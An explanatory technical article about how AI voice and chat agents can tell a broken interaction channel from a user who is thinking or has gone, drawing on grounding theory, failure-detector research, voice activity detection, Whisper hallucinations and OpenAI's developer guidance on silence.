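# How AI agents should detect and respond to a broken conversation channel

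## What an interaction channel is and the ways it breaks

An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools and people so that it can act as well as talk, for example by moving a delivery or refunding a ticket. Its interaction channel is everything that carries messages between it and the person it serves. On a phone call, the channel runs from the caller's microphone through the phone network and the software that detects and transcribes speech, and back to the caller's ear. In a chat window, it consists of the text box, the upload button, the servers and the screen.

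Any part of the channel can stop working, often without an error message. The agent must then infer from indirect signs that something is missing, or it will answer a message it never received in full. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a degraded channel affects performance. In this benchmark, simulated customers phone a voice agent and ask for help with orders, flights and phone plans. Three commercial voice models, released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31 to 51 percent of the tasks over clean audio, but 26 to 38 percent once the researchers added noise, lost audio, varied accents and interruptions. Accents reduced performance the most, so only part of the drop comes from the line itself.

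### The path of a spoken turn

Suppose a woman phones a furniture shop and asks, "Can you move my delivery to Thursday?" Her microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, and the phone system compresses it. The benchmark by Ray and colleagues imitates G.711, a common compression standard, at 8,000 samples a second. That rate cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. The network then sends the audio in short frames, and some never arrive. The benchmark's realistic condition drops about 2 percent of frames, in bursts. A long enough burst can remove "Thursday" and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

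Voice activity detection comes next. This software decides moment by moment whether the incoming audio contains speech. Together AI's transcription service does this by computing a speech probability for each frame and comparing it with a threshold. After enough silence, the software ends the turn. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* gives sample settings of 0.5 for the threshold and half a second for the required silence. With those settings, the software may well end a caller's turn while she is looking for her order number.

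A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and can garble words or produce words that nobody spoke. The language model takes the text, looks up the order if necessary, and writes a reply. Speech synthesis converts the reply into audio, which crosses the network again and plays to the caller.

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, calls this arrangement a chained pipeline and recommends it to developers who want to inspect the text between stages. But each stage works only from the previous stage's output. If the recogniser writes "Tuesday" when the user said "Thursday" over a crackling line, the language model receives only the wrong word, with no sign that the audio was unclear. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) lists information lost between models among its drawbacks.

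A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcript in between. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, this gives the model more information about the caller's tone and inflection. In principle, the model can also hear crackle on the line. It still depends on the microphone, the network and the playback, and in turn-based versions voice activity detection still decides when it may answer. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has no fixed turns. It processes incoming audio while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or use a tool, but it still has nothing to process if the microphone is dead.

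Text chat has no audio stages, which removes most of the ways to garble a message, but it also makes pauses less informative. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media by what each lets people do. Telephone speech reaches the listener as the speaker produces it and then fades, whereas typed messages stay available for review. A listener on the phone may take even a brief delay as a sign that the speaker has dropped out, but the same delay goes unnoticed in email. An agent in a chat window therefore learns very little from a ten-minute pause.

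In all of these designs, the model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its input, runs its tools, keeps its timers (including any that measure how long a user has been silent) and delivers its output. To look up an order, for example, the model only writes out the name of a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function and puts the result into the conversation.

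The harness also determines whether the model's record of the conversation matches what the person heard. When a caller interrupts the agent mid-sentence, the model may already have generated the whole sentence, even though the caller heard only a third of it. OpenAI's remedy for one common type of connection is for the developer's software to stop playback, note how many milliseconds have played, and delete the unplayed remainder from the conversation. If a developer leaves this out, the model continues as though the caller had heard the whole sentence, including, for example, a delivery date that was never played.

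### Clark's levels of joint action

Research on human conversation provides terms for describing where communication failed. The central one is grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan define its goal as a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People read phone numbers back because a phone number needs a stricter criterion than gossip. Clark and Brennan also argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting answer. The absence of complaints is not enough, since a listener who heard nothing would not know to complain.

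*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) shows how much it helps a speaker to have evidence that the listener understands. In the experiment, one person told another how to build ten Lego models. Pairs worked much more slowly when the instructor could not see the builder's blocks. Builders made many more errors when they worked from recorded instructions, with no return channel to the instructor.

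Herbert Clark divided communication into four levels in *Using Language* (1996). Clark and Krych illustrate them with Alan asking Beth whether she was there "when they erected the new signs". Beth must attend to his voice; if she misses it, she says "What?" She must perceive his words; if she missed "erected", she might ask, "Did what to the new signs?" She must understand what he means; in the recorded conversation, she asked which signs. Finally, she must take up the question, by answering it or declining to.

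*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) explains two properties that make the levels useful for diagnosis. The first, which Clark calls upward completion, is that a listener can complete a level only by completing all those beneath it. A channel can therefore fail at one level while everything below it works. For example, a caller may be on the line and attending while half her words drop out, or every word may arrive but the agent cannot tell which order she means. The second property is downward evidence, which means that completing one level is evidence that the levels below it are complete. If someone sits down when asked to, they have evidently attended, heard and understood.

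Downward evidence is less reliable when the listener is a language model. People take a fitting reply as proof that their words arrived, but a model can write a fluent, fitting reply to half a sentence by filling the gap with fabrication (stating as fact something its input did not contain). The caller then appears to have been heard, so she has no reason to repeat herself.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013) builds Clark's levels into Quartet, an architecture for spoken dialogue systems tried out at Microsoft. Quartet separately estimates whether the user is attending to the system, whether the words came through, whether the system has identified the user's goal, and whether the joint activity as a whole is on track. In one example, a visitor looks straight at an automated receptionist's camera and speaks, but the speech recogniser returns a jumble. The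 visitor is attending but the words didn't come through, so the receptionist says that it may not have heard properly and asks the visitor to repeat what they said.

Another of their systems changes presentation slides on spoken command. When the presenter faces the audience and carries on lecturing, the microphone picks up every word, though none of it is meant for the machine. Paek and Horvitz call this state "signal but no channel", using "channel" to mean only attention. The case does not fit Clark's ladder neatly, because the ladder describes two people cooperating, whereas a recogniser transcribes whatever reaches it. For a machine, perceiving can therefore succeed even when attending has failed. *A Multi-Level Multimodal Dialogue System for Humanoid Robots* (2026) still draws on the ladder's levels for a robot that tracks the task, the turn and the speech as separate states.

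### A classification of failures

The levels show where in the process of understanding a failure occurred. It also matters to an engineer which way the message was travelling and who or what was at the other end. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Where it lies | Example | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | Person to agent | A caller reads out her order number with the phone on mute. | Silence |
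| The wrong thing arrives | Person to agent | A caller asks for fifteen chairs and the recogniser writes "fifty". | A clean, plausible sentence |
| The agent's output is lost | Agent to person | The agent reads out a booking code while the caller's train goes through a tunnel. | Silence, or a reply that does not fit |
| Nobody is there | Far end | A voicemail system answers, and the agent begins a dental reminder. | A recorded greeting, a tone, then silence |
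| The wrong party is there | Far end | A patient's brother picks up her phone and says "yes" to every question. | Ordinary, cooperative speech |

As the last column shows, three of the five failures can end in the same silence, and the other two can look like a conversation that is going well. An agent that correctly detects a silence still does not know whether to speak up, repeat its last sentence or hang up. "The wrong thing" also includes sound that is not a message. In its advice on prompting voice models, OpenAI lists hold music, television audio, side conversations, silence and background noise as input that should not make the agent announce what it is about to do.

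### Silent and signalled failure

A signalled failure is a fault that the software reports explicitly to the agent. For example, OpenAI's voice service sends an error event when a developer's software submits a command that the server cannot accept, and the event can identify the command. A silent failure produces no error message, so the agent either infers it or misses it.

Many problems on a call produce no such event. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes several. Muting the input leaves the session running, and the model can go on talking. A gap in the incoming transcript may be a network delay, but to the agent it looks as if the caller has stopped speaking. When a developer's software asks the model to greet a caller, the service acknowledges the request, but this does not confirm that the model spoke the greeting or that anyone's device played it. Clark and Brennan noticed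 the same weakness in email in 1991, when senders might or might not learn whether a message had been delivered.

Whether a fault is silent can depend more on the harness than on the fault. A dropped connection usually raises an error, but if that error goes only to a log file, the model continues the conversation without it, and the failure is as silent to the model as a muted microphone. OpenAI advises developers who test voice agents to count dropped audio, timeouts and connection failures separately from task scores, which at least keeps channel faults from being counted as bad answers.

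### A broken channel or an ambiguous request

A message can be confusing even when the channel works. Suppose a customer with two open orders, one for a lamp and one for a desk, says "cancel it", and the agent receives exactly those words. The problem is at the level of understanding, so the agent should ask "Which order?"

Suppose the same customer says, "If it can't get here by Friday, cancel it," and the network drops everything before the comma. The agent again receives "cancel it", but this case is more dangerous because the message looks complete. Asking "Which order?" does not help, because the customer believes the agent heard her condition. She answers "the lamp", and the agent cancels a lamp that would have arrived on Thursday.

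One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether an exact repeat would solve the problem. Benotti and Blackburn point out that someone who is asked to repeat can say the same words again, while someone asked what they meant has to rephrase. Saying "cancel it" again would not help the customer with two orders, so that request is ambiguous. The other call has a broken channel, because repeating the whole sentence over a working line would solve the problem.

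An observer who knows what the customer said can use the test to classify cases well enough, but the agent cannot tell from the words alone which case it is in. It needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as missing frames, a turn that begins abruptly in mid-speech, or a low confidence score from the recogniser. A chained pipeline that passes only text to the language model discards this evidence.

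People also confuse trouble hearing a word with trouble understanding it. In a recorded conversation that Benotti and Blackburn reproduce, George mentions "spunyarn" and his listener says, "Spunyarn?" George takes this as a hearing problem and confirms the word, so the listener then has to ask what spunyarn is (tarred rope). An agent can avoid this extra exchange by making clear in its question what the problem is. Quartet, for example, says, "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did you want a shuttle?", so the person knows the problem was hearing. When a message may be both incomplete and ambiguous, upward completion implies that the agent should recover the words before asking what they refer to.

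### Missed failures and false alarms

An agent that watches for broken channels can make two kinds of error. In a missed failure, the agent treats a broken channel as working, as when it cancels the lamp. In a false alarm, it treats a working channel as broken, so a customer who says "cancel it" and means it has to repeat herself.

Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other because working and broken channels can show the same signs. For example, some working calls crackle, so crackling doesn't prove a fault, and a damaged sentence can still sound clean. The agent has to choose how high its score for a possible fault must be before it acts, and moving that threshold trades one error for the other. Voice activity detection has the same trade-off. OpenAI notes that a higher threshold requires louder audio and may work better in noisy places. It will filter out more noise from a television,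 but also more of a soft-spoken caller's speech, so a working line starts to look dead.

The threshold for asking depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that the channel is broken, *M* the harm from carrying on over a broken channel, and *F* the harm from a needless question. The expected harm is *pM* for carrying on and (1 − *p*)*F* for asking, assuming that a question asked over a broken channel does no harm. Asking is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a wrong cancellation is nine times as bad as a needless question, the agent should ask when the probability of a fault is above one in ten. If it is only telling the caller the shop's opening hours, the threshold should be much higher. Paek and Horvitz's Quartet uses this kind of comparison of expected harms and benefits to choose its responses, including whether to act on speech or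 ignore it as overheard.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare, because they can outnumber the real ones. If 10 turns in 1,000 are broken, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it raises about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. Users then have to repeat themselves about 50 times unnecessarily, which will tempt developers to make the detector less sensitive.

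An agent can also avoid one error entirely by making the other. In tests by Ray and colleagues, OpenAI's voice model of February 2026 scored 100 percent on responsiveness, so it practically never left a caller without an answer. But it treated nearly every sound as a message, and scored 6 percent on selectivity, which measures whether an agent ignores coughs, murmurs and asides.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. Quartet used a camera to judge whether the user was facing the machine, which separates a command from a lecture far better than volume does. OpenAI offers a form of turn detection that takes the words into account, so a caller who trails off with "uhhm" gets more time than one who has finished a sentence. This adds delay, which a caller on a telephone may mistake for a dead line.

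## Silence: a user thinking, a user gone or a failed line

Suppose the furniture shop's voice agent asks a caller for her order number and then hears eight seconds of silence. The silence sounds the same whether she is searching her email for the number, has put the phone down to answer the door, or was reading the number out when the line failed. If she is searching, the agent should leave her alone, but if the line has failed, waiting won't help.

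### Working out the cause of a silence

The agent can still estimate how likely each cause is from how likely it was before the silence and how often it produces a silence this long. Suppose that, before the silence, there is a 90 percent chance that the caller is there and thinking, a 6 percent chance that she has gone and a 4 percent chance that the line is broken. Suppose also that a thinking caller stays silent for eight seconds only 5 percent of the time, while an absent caller or a broken line always does. These figures are invented, but the method is the same with measured ones.

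Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of silence gives 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for thinking, 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 for gone and 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 for broken. Dividing each by their total, 0.145, gives about 31 percent for thinking, 41 percent for gone and 28 percent for broken. The silence has made thinking much less likely, but no cause reaches 50 percent. "Gone" is still one and a half times as likely as "broken" because both produce silence every time. A longer silence would make thinking even less likely, but it would not change that ratio.

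The agent could now send a channel check, a message such as "Can you hear me?" sent only to test whether the other side can hear and reply. Suppose a thinking caller leaves it unanswered 10 percent of the time, and nobody answers if the caller has gone or the line is broken. An unanswered check then cuts the chance that the caller is thinking to about 4 percent, but a departed caller is still one and a half times as likely as a broken line.

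To tell a broken line from a user who has gone, the agent needs evidence that depends on the line and not on the person. The network carries audio in small packets, and the harness can count them as they arrive. Suppose packets are absent 2 percent of the time on a working line, whether or not anyone is holding the phone, and 90 percent of the time on a broken one. If the packets have stopped, a broken line becomes 30 times as likely as a user who has gone.

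| What the agent knows | Thinking | Gone | Line broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the silence | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Eight seconds of silence | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Silence, and no answer to a channel check | 4% | 57% | 38% |
| Silence, no answer, and no packets | under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| Silence, no answer, but packets still arriving | 7% | 87% | 6% |

It makes sense to check the packets first, since counting them doesn't disturb the caller. If they have stopped, the silence and the missing packets together put the chance of a broken line at about 94 percent, and a spoken question would probably not reach her. If they are still arriving, there is about a 41 percent chance that she is thinking and a 55 percent chance that she has gone, and a channel check is most useful in this case.

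The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent for any given cause, which is too simple. A caller who has put the phone down to fetch a bill is silent and also can't answer the check, so the true chance that she is coming back with the number is higher than 4 percent.

Packets are imperfect evidence too. A phone with a dead microphone can keep sending packets that contain no speech, which is one reason the figure for broken lines is 90 percent and not 100. Some phones save capacity by sending fewer packets when the speaker is quiet, and on those lines missing packets are much weaker evidence of a failure. The agent can't rely on the sound of the line instead. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that a recorded call-centre line carries digital silence (samples of exactly zero) between the speaker's turns, and that this silence made up 51 percent of the recording.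 On such a line, an agent that took digital silence for a dead microphone would raise a false alarm at almost every pause.

The model also has no direct access to the packets. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that WebRTC, the transport OpenAI uses for live audio, can stretch the sound slightly when packets arrive late and speed it up afterwards. This helps listeners, but it hides a sign of trouble before the audio reaches the model, so the harness has to pass on the packet count.

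### How long people normally pause

The estimate depends heavily on the 5 percent figure for a thinking caller. If callers who are asked for an order number stay silent for eight seconds 20 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that a caller who has been silent that long is thinking. It therefore helps to know how long people usually take to reply.

People in conversation usually reply very quickly. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of the research, reports that the most common gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds and that 70 to 82 percent of changes of speaker take less than half a second. In one early set of sixteen phone calls between American friends, the average gap was between 345 and 456 milliseconds. People do this by predicting the end of the other person's turn and preparing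 a reply in advance. Someone who waited for the silence would need about 200 milliseconds to recognise it and at least as long again to start speaking. A voice agent that ends the caller's turn after half a second of silence is therefore already slower than most people before it starts work on its answer.

Eight seconds is far longer than these averages, but they come from conversations in which people mostly had something ready to say. Levinson and Torreira note that questions with "what" or "where" take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions, and that longer answers need more preparation. A caller asked for an order number may have to get it from another room. The useful figure is how long callers take to answer that particular question, which a shop could measure from its recorded calls.

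The meaning of a pause also depends on how well the speakers know each other. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. The average gap was 248 milliseconds, and they counted anything over two seconds as long. Participants later watched their recordings and rated how connected they had felt at each moment. Friends had more long gaps than strangers and felt more connected as they entered them, while strangers felt less connected. A caller and a shop's voice agent are closer to strangers, so a long silence from the agent is likely to feel awkward, but a long silence from the caller does not necessarily mean something is wrong.

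It also matters whether the last speaker asked for a reply. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, finds silences of several seconds that the speakers do not treat as a problem, often when nobody has been chosen to speak next. A limit of about a second and a half seems to apply only when the current speaker has chosen the next one, for instance by asking a question. Silence after "What is your order number?" is therefore better evidence of a fault than silence after "I've moved your delivery to Thursday," which needs no answer.

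People also misread silences. In *Why are you so slow?*, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2014) studied phone conversations with transmission delays of up to 1.2 seconds. The delay didn't affect how participants rated the quality of the call, but at high delays they judged the other person to be less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious. They blamed the other person for a fault in the line. An agent makes the same mistake if it assumes every slow caller is thinking.

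### Why no timeout can settle the question

Even a well-chosen timeout may not be enough for an agent to determine whether a silent caller is gone. Computer scientists met the same problem when they built systems out of many machines, each of which has to know whether the others are still running. A crashed machine sends nothing, but a machine that is merely slow can also be silent.

Suppose an agent decides that a caller has gone after 20 seconds of silence. One caller has left for good, while another is still there and answers after 21 seconds. The agent receives the same thing from both for the first 20 seconds, so any rule based on silence must give the same verdict for both, and one verdict will be wrong. A 60-second timeout has the same problem when an answer takes 61 seconds. A timeout is reliable only if there is a known limit on how long an answer can take. Some machines on a well-controlled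 network have such a limit, but a person looking for an order number does not.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accepted that mistakes were unavoidable and asked how good a detector had to be in order to be useful. In their model, each machine has a failure detector that keeps a list of the machines it suspects of having crashed. It can add a machine to the list by mistake and remove it later. They judge detectors by two properties:

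- **Completeness** means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that has really crashed.
- **Accuracy** limits how often the detector suspects machines that are still running.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector can be complete by always suspecting everyone, or accurate by never suspecting anyone. An incomplete detector misses failures and an inaccurate one raises false alarms, which are the two errors described in the previous section.

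Chandra and Toueg proved that weak versions of the two properties are enough for machines to reach a common decision, as long as a majority keep running. For each crashed machine, at least one working machine must eventually suspect it permanently. At least one working machine must also eventually become permanently free of suspicion. The detector may keep making mistakes about the others forever.

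They also describe how to build such a detector. Each machine regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If a message is late, the receiver adds the sender to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the receiver removes the sender from the list and allows it more time in future. In theory, this still fails when delays have no limit, because every new timeout could be too short. In many practical systems, though, the timeout soon becomes long enough.

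A voice agent could borrow this idea. If a caller took 14 seconds to find her order number, the harness could allow her 20 seconds to find her postcode, for that call only. But a caller who is thinking doesn't regularly signal that she is still there. Her phone does send regular packets, so the harness can detect a broken line when they stop, but it can't tell from them whether she has left the room. To find out, the agent can use a channel check, in which it asks the caller to respond.

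The agent's problem is also harder than the one Chandra and Toueg study because a phone connection can fail. They assume that the connections between machines always work, so a missing message can only mean that a machine has crashed or is slow. They also assume that a crashed machine never recovers, whereas an absent caller can come back.

Their paper argues that a false suspicion should cause delay but not a wrong result, so a working machine must still be able to do its job even if every other machine suspects it has failed. They contrast this with an earlier system called Isis, which forced a wrongly suspected machine to shut down and so made the suspicion true. An agent does the same thing if it hangs up on a caller who is still looking for her order number, and the call log will then show that she had gone.

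### Timers, reminders and a tool for staying quiet

A turn-based voice model replies only when something triggers a reply, usually the end of the caller's speech. That trigger never occurs if the caller doesn't speak. For this reason, AudioCodes, which connects voice agents to phone networks, offers developers an inactivity reminder; it says speech-to-speech models otherwise keep waiting.

OpenAI's version is a setting called `idle_timeout_ms`, which accepts values from 5 to 30 seconds. Suppose a developer sets it to ten seconds and the agent asks a caller for the order number. The clock starts when the question should have finished playing. According to OpenAI, the service calculates this time by adding the length of the audio to the time at which the response was complete. The agent may therefore wait for an answer to a question that the caller's phone never played.

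If voice activity detection finds no speech for ten seconds, the service sends a timeout event to the developer's software. According to *Class InputAudioBufferTimeoutTriggered*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, the service then adds the seemingly empty audio to the conversation, much as if the caller had taken a turn, and has the model respond. Usually the model prompts the caller to continue. But a speech-to-speech model may detect and answer speech that was too quiet for the detector, so the timeout also gives the agent a second chance to notice a soft-spoken caller. A chained pipeline would have to send the same audio through a speech recogniser, which can output words even when nobody has spoken.

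The setting works only with the simpler form of voice activity detection, which detects speech by its volume. A developer who prefers the version that takes account of the caller's words has to build a separate timer. That version has its own time limits of 2, 4 or 8 seconds, depending on how eagerly the developer wants the agent to respond, but these govern how long the service waits for a caller to finish something she has started saying.

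*WebSocket*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that over a WebSocket connection the timeout produced the same event as the end of ordinary speech. The developer's software therefore could not distinguish the model's answer to the caller from its response to silence. This is one person's account, and OpenAI's reference pages describe a separate event for the timeout. The behavior is worth checking before relying on that event, because software that mistakes the timeout for speech will record ten seconds of silence as a turn by the caller.

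Timers deal with agents that wait too long. Agents also speak when they should stay quiet, because a turn-based model that receives audio tends to reply to it. If the caller coughs while she is searching, voice activity detection may treat the cough as speech and trigger the model to reply, "Sorry, I didn't catch that."

OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide* suggests giving the model a tool called `wait_for_user`, which takes no arguments and does nothing. When the latest audio is a cough or a television, the model calls the tool instead of speaking, the harness ends the turn, and the caller hears nothing. The sample instructions also forbid phrases like "I'm here" and "Take your time", which are meant to reassure the caller but would interrupt them.

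The wait tool can cancel out the idle timeout. After ten seconds, the service sends the model silent audio to prompt it to speak. But a model that follows the sample instructions calls `wait_for_user` when the latest audio is silent, and produces no speech. Both features work as designed, yet a caller on a failing line is not asked anything. A developer who uses both has to tell the model how long a silence should last before it asks the caller a question.

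### The conflict in OpenAI's guidance on silence

The same guide makes this harder by giving two different rules for silence. The sample instructions on background audio tell the model to call `wait_for_user` when the latest audio is silence, and not to ask the caller anything. A few pages later, the sample instructions on unclear audio include "silent" in the definition of unclear, and tell the model to ask the caller to repeat herself without calling any tools. A developer who pastes both into a prompt gives the model contradictory instructions.

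OpenAI does explain when each rule applies. It tells developers to use the wait tool for audio that isn't addressed to the agent, and to have the model ask for clarification when the user is clearly speaking to it but is unintelligible. That covers hold music and mumbling, and it suggests that silence also calls for the wait tool, since a silent caller is not clearly speaking. But this advice isn't in the sample instructions, so the model won't see it unless the developer adds it. This matters more than it would have with older models, because OpenAI warns that this one follows instructions more literally and that conflicts between them do more harm.

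The word "silent" may be left over from the guidance for the earlier model, gpt-realtime-1.5. That guidance has a similar rule that also counts silence as unclear audio, though it lets developers choose between asking for clarification and repeating the last question.

When a turn-based model receives a silent turn because a noise set off voice activity detection, it should stay quiet. If the turn came because the idle timeout ran out, it should probably speak. The model may not be able to tell from the audio which has happened, but the harness can if it runs the timer itself.

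The conflict has a fairly simple fix. The developer should delete "silent" from the definition of unclear audio, so that the wait tool handles short silences. The harness should time the long ones, check whether packets are still arriving, and explicitly instruct the model when a question is due, such as "The caller has not answered for ten seconds and the line is working. Ask once whether she is still there." The developer in the forum post was already considering a separate timer, though for a different reason.

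Developers would need to test whether this works better than either of OpenAI's rules. They could play the agent recordings of callers who were thinking, callers who had left and lines that had failed, then count the needless questions and missed failures under each set of instructions. OpenAI's guide recommends this kind of testing in general but gives no results for silence.

OpenAI's newer guidance, *Prompting GPT-Live*, avoids the contradiction. It offers an optional rule that tells the model to keep listening while the user pauses to think, and not to treat a cough, music or nearby conversation as a request. Its advice on unclear speech covers names, dates and numbers, but not silence. It also varies the model's patience by job. In one example, a Hindi tutor gives a beginner long pauses and does not finish the learner's sentences, while a debating partner is told to interrupt.

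Since GPT-Live has no fixed turns, it also receives silence as it happens. OpenAI lists better handling of silence and background noise among GPT-Live's strengths. But receiving the whole silence doesn't solve the problem in the table above. The optional rule sets no limit on how long to keep listening, so an agent that follows it could keep waiting after the line has failed.

### When noise makes silence harder to detect

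All of these timers depend on the software detecting when the caller is silent, which it often can't do on a noisy line. If the caller has left and a television is still playing, voice activity detection may keep detecting speech, so the idle timeout never runs out. Zolkepli's experiments show that cleaning the audio first can make detection worse.

Zolkepli, of the Malaysian company Scicom, studied how often noise stops a voice agent while it is speaking. Agents built with LiveKit, a common toolkit, held whole conversations with simulated phone callers. There were 16 conditions, with three calls planned for each. One was a clean line, and the others had babble, street sounds, household sounds, music or another person's voice in the background, each at three volumes. Zolkepli then ran every filter on the same audio, from 816 calls, to compare them fairly.

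The agent paused whenever voice activity detection registered half a second of speech. About a tenth of a second of noise was enough to trigger a pause, because the detector takes a moment to switch off. A pause counted as false if the caller had not spoken in the previous two seconds.

| Filter on the caller's audio | False pauses per minute of agent speech |
|---|---|
| None | 2.77 |
| GTCRN (removes noise) | 5.33 |
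| Inworld Voice Isolator (acts as a noise remover) | 4.52 |
| VoxLock (keeps only the caller's voice) | 1.18 |
| Zolkepli's main model (keeps only the caller's voice) | 1.05 |

GTCRN, a noise remover, nearly doubled the false pauses. This is unlikely to be chance, since the 90 percent intervals for GTCRN (4.31 to 6.39) and for no filter (1.91 to 3.73) do not overlap. Zolkepli attributes the increase to noise removers keeping all speech, including a television or a colleague at the next desk. With the hiss and traffic gone, the background voice sounds more like someone talking to the agent. In a separate test on real recordings, in stretches where only a background voice was talking, the detector reported new speech 5.09 times a minute on the raw audio, 6.54 times after GTCRN, and 0.13 times after Zolkepli's main model, which learns the caller's voice during the call and removes the others.

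A false pause can also cause the silence that the agent then has to explain. If the agent stops halfway through a question and waits for the caller, while she waits for the rest of the question, both go quiet even though the line is working.

Software that removes other voices sometimes removes the caller's as well. The detector missed 0.4 percent of the callers' turns with no filter and 6.8 percent with VoxLock, because VoxLock can mistake background music for the caller while she waits for the greeting. An agent would record those missed turns as silence. Zolkepli's main model missed only 0.7 percent, but speech recognition got 13.4 percent of the callers' words wrong on the filtered audio, compared with 7.4 percent on the unfiltered audio. The models also had trouble with callers who spoke again after a pause. In one test, a caller who resumed after seven seconds of silence lost 5.4 percent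 of the louder parts of her speech, so the filter may damage an order number that she paused to find.

These results come from simulated callers and one particular detector, and Zolkepli was comparing the company's own models with competitors'. But the finding about noise removal does not depend on that comparison, and it held for both noise removers in the test. It seems to contradict OpenAI, which says that its noise reduction can make voice activity detection more accurate and reduce false positives. Zolkepli did not test OpenAI's filter, so both could be right. A filter's effect depends largely on what it leaves in the audio when the caller stops talking. The Inworld filter reduced the volume of these pauses by only 5.8 decibels, and the detector falsely detected speech in 15.4 percent of them, up from 11.8 percent on the raw line. The filters that did well replaced the pauses with digital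 silence, which contains no sound to trigger the detector.

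## Speech that is garbled or invented by the recogniser

Some speech recognisers turn a caller's silence or background noise into fluent sentences, and the agent then answers words that nobody spoke. They can also turn what the caller did say into a different, equally fluent sentence, and neither fault raises an error.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems distinguish non-understandings, in which the system detects that it cannot interpret what the user said, from misunderstandings, in which it accepts a wrong interpretation without detecting the error. Suppose a caller asks the furniture shop for fifteen chairs. If the recogniser returns a jumble with a low confidence score, the agent can ask her to repeat the request, and she loses a few seconds. If it returns "fifty chairs", the agent orders fifty without noticing the mistake.

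A misunderstanding therefore goes undetected until something exposes it. The caller may notice when the agent reads the order back, or when the lorry arrives. Developers can turn some misunderstandings into non-understandings by having the agent ask again whenever the recogniser's confidence is low, but this also causes more false alarms.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) separates two recogniser errors that can cause misunderstandings: mishearing, such as writing "this guy" for "the sky", and hallucination, where the text has no connection to the sound or the meaning. A caller who hears a mishearing read back can often guess what went wrong, but an invented sentence gives her no clue. Because the two errors are hard to tell apart when somebody is speaking, the researchers used recordings without speech, in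 which any words must be invented.

Typed messages can be garbled too, but the damage is usually visible. If a program reads a message in a different character encoding from the one it was saved in, "café" may arrive as "cafÃ©", which a language model can generally repair. A message in Hindi may arrive as a row of question marks, which can't be repaired, so the agent should ask for it again. The dangerous faults leave text that looks normal. Software that deletes characters it can't read will turn "2½ metres" into "2 metres", and a customer will get a table that is too short.

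### Why Whisper writes sentences over silence

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and run. It covers 99 languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, and that developers have used Whisper's transcripts to train several other recognisers.

Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into numbers, padding anything shorter. Its decoder, in effect a small language model, then writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the audio and the text it has already written. When someone speaks clearly, the audio determines the next word. When nobody speaks, the audio doesn't point to any particular word, so the choice depends on what usually came next in the training data, which after "thank" is often "you".

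The decoder can leave a transcript empty only by ending it before writing anything. Zolkepli argues that Whisper is worst at this because it was trained to write fluent text. Its most common inventions include "Thanks for watching" and "subtitles by the amara org community", which Barański and colleagues attribute to training on transcripts of online videos.

The decoder can also get stuck repeating the same words. Zolkepli tested this with 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase was repeated a known number of times. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote the right number of repeats, but a faster version called turbo wrote 18 times too many. A loop is easy to detect, unlike an invented "Thank you", because the repetition is visible in the transcript. If a harness finds the same word six times in a row, it can discard the transcript and have the agent ask again.

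Developers can stop invented text outside the model in several ways. They can run voice activity detection first, so that only speech reaches Whisper. They can also discard output when Whisper assigns a high probability to there being no speech, or delete phrases that it is known to invent. But these protections depend on the surrounding software. vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, does not offer Whisper's no-speech threshold, so a developer who moves to it can lose that protection without changing the model.

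### A silence that becomes consent

Suppose the furniture shop's agent says, "Moving your delivery to Thursday costs £20. Shall I go ahead?" The caller puts her phone on the kitchen counter and goes to check the calendar. A cupboard door bangs. Voice activity detection mistakes the bang for speech and ends her turn after half a second of quiet. The harness sends about a second of kitchen noise to the recogniser, which transcribes it as "Thank you."

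The language model now has a question followed by a polite reply. Nothing in the text distinguishes an invented "Thank you" from a real one, so the model treats it as a yes, charges the caller's card and changes the date. The speech synthesiser confirms this aloud, but nobody is in the kitchen to hear it. When the caller returns to say that Thursday is no good, the shop's log shows that the agent asked for her consent and received it, and the error can be found only in the audio.

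The example is invented, but each step can happen, and nothing after the voice activity detector could catch its mistake.

### How often recognisers invent words

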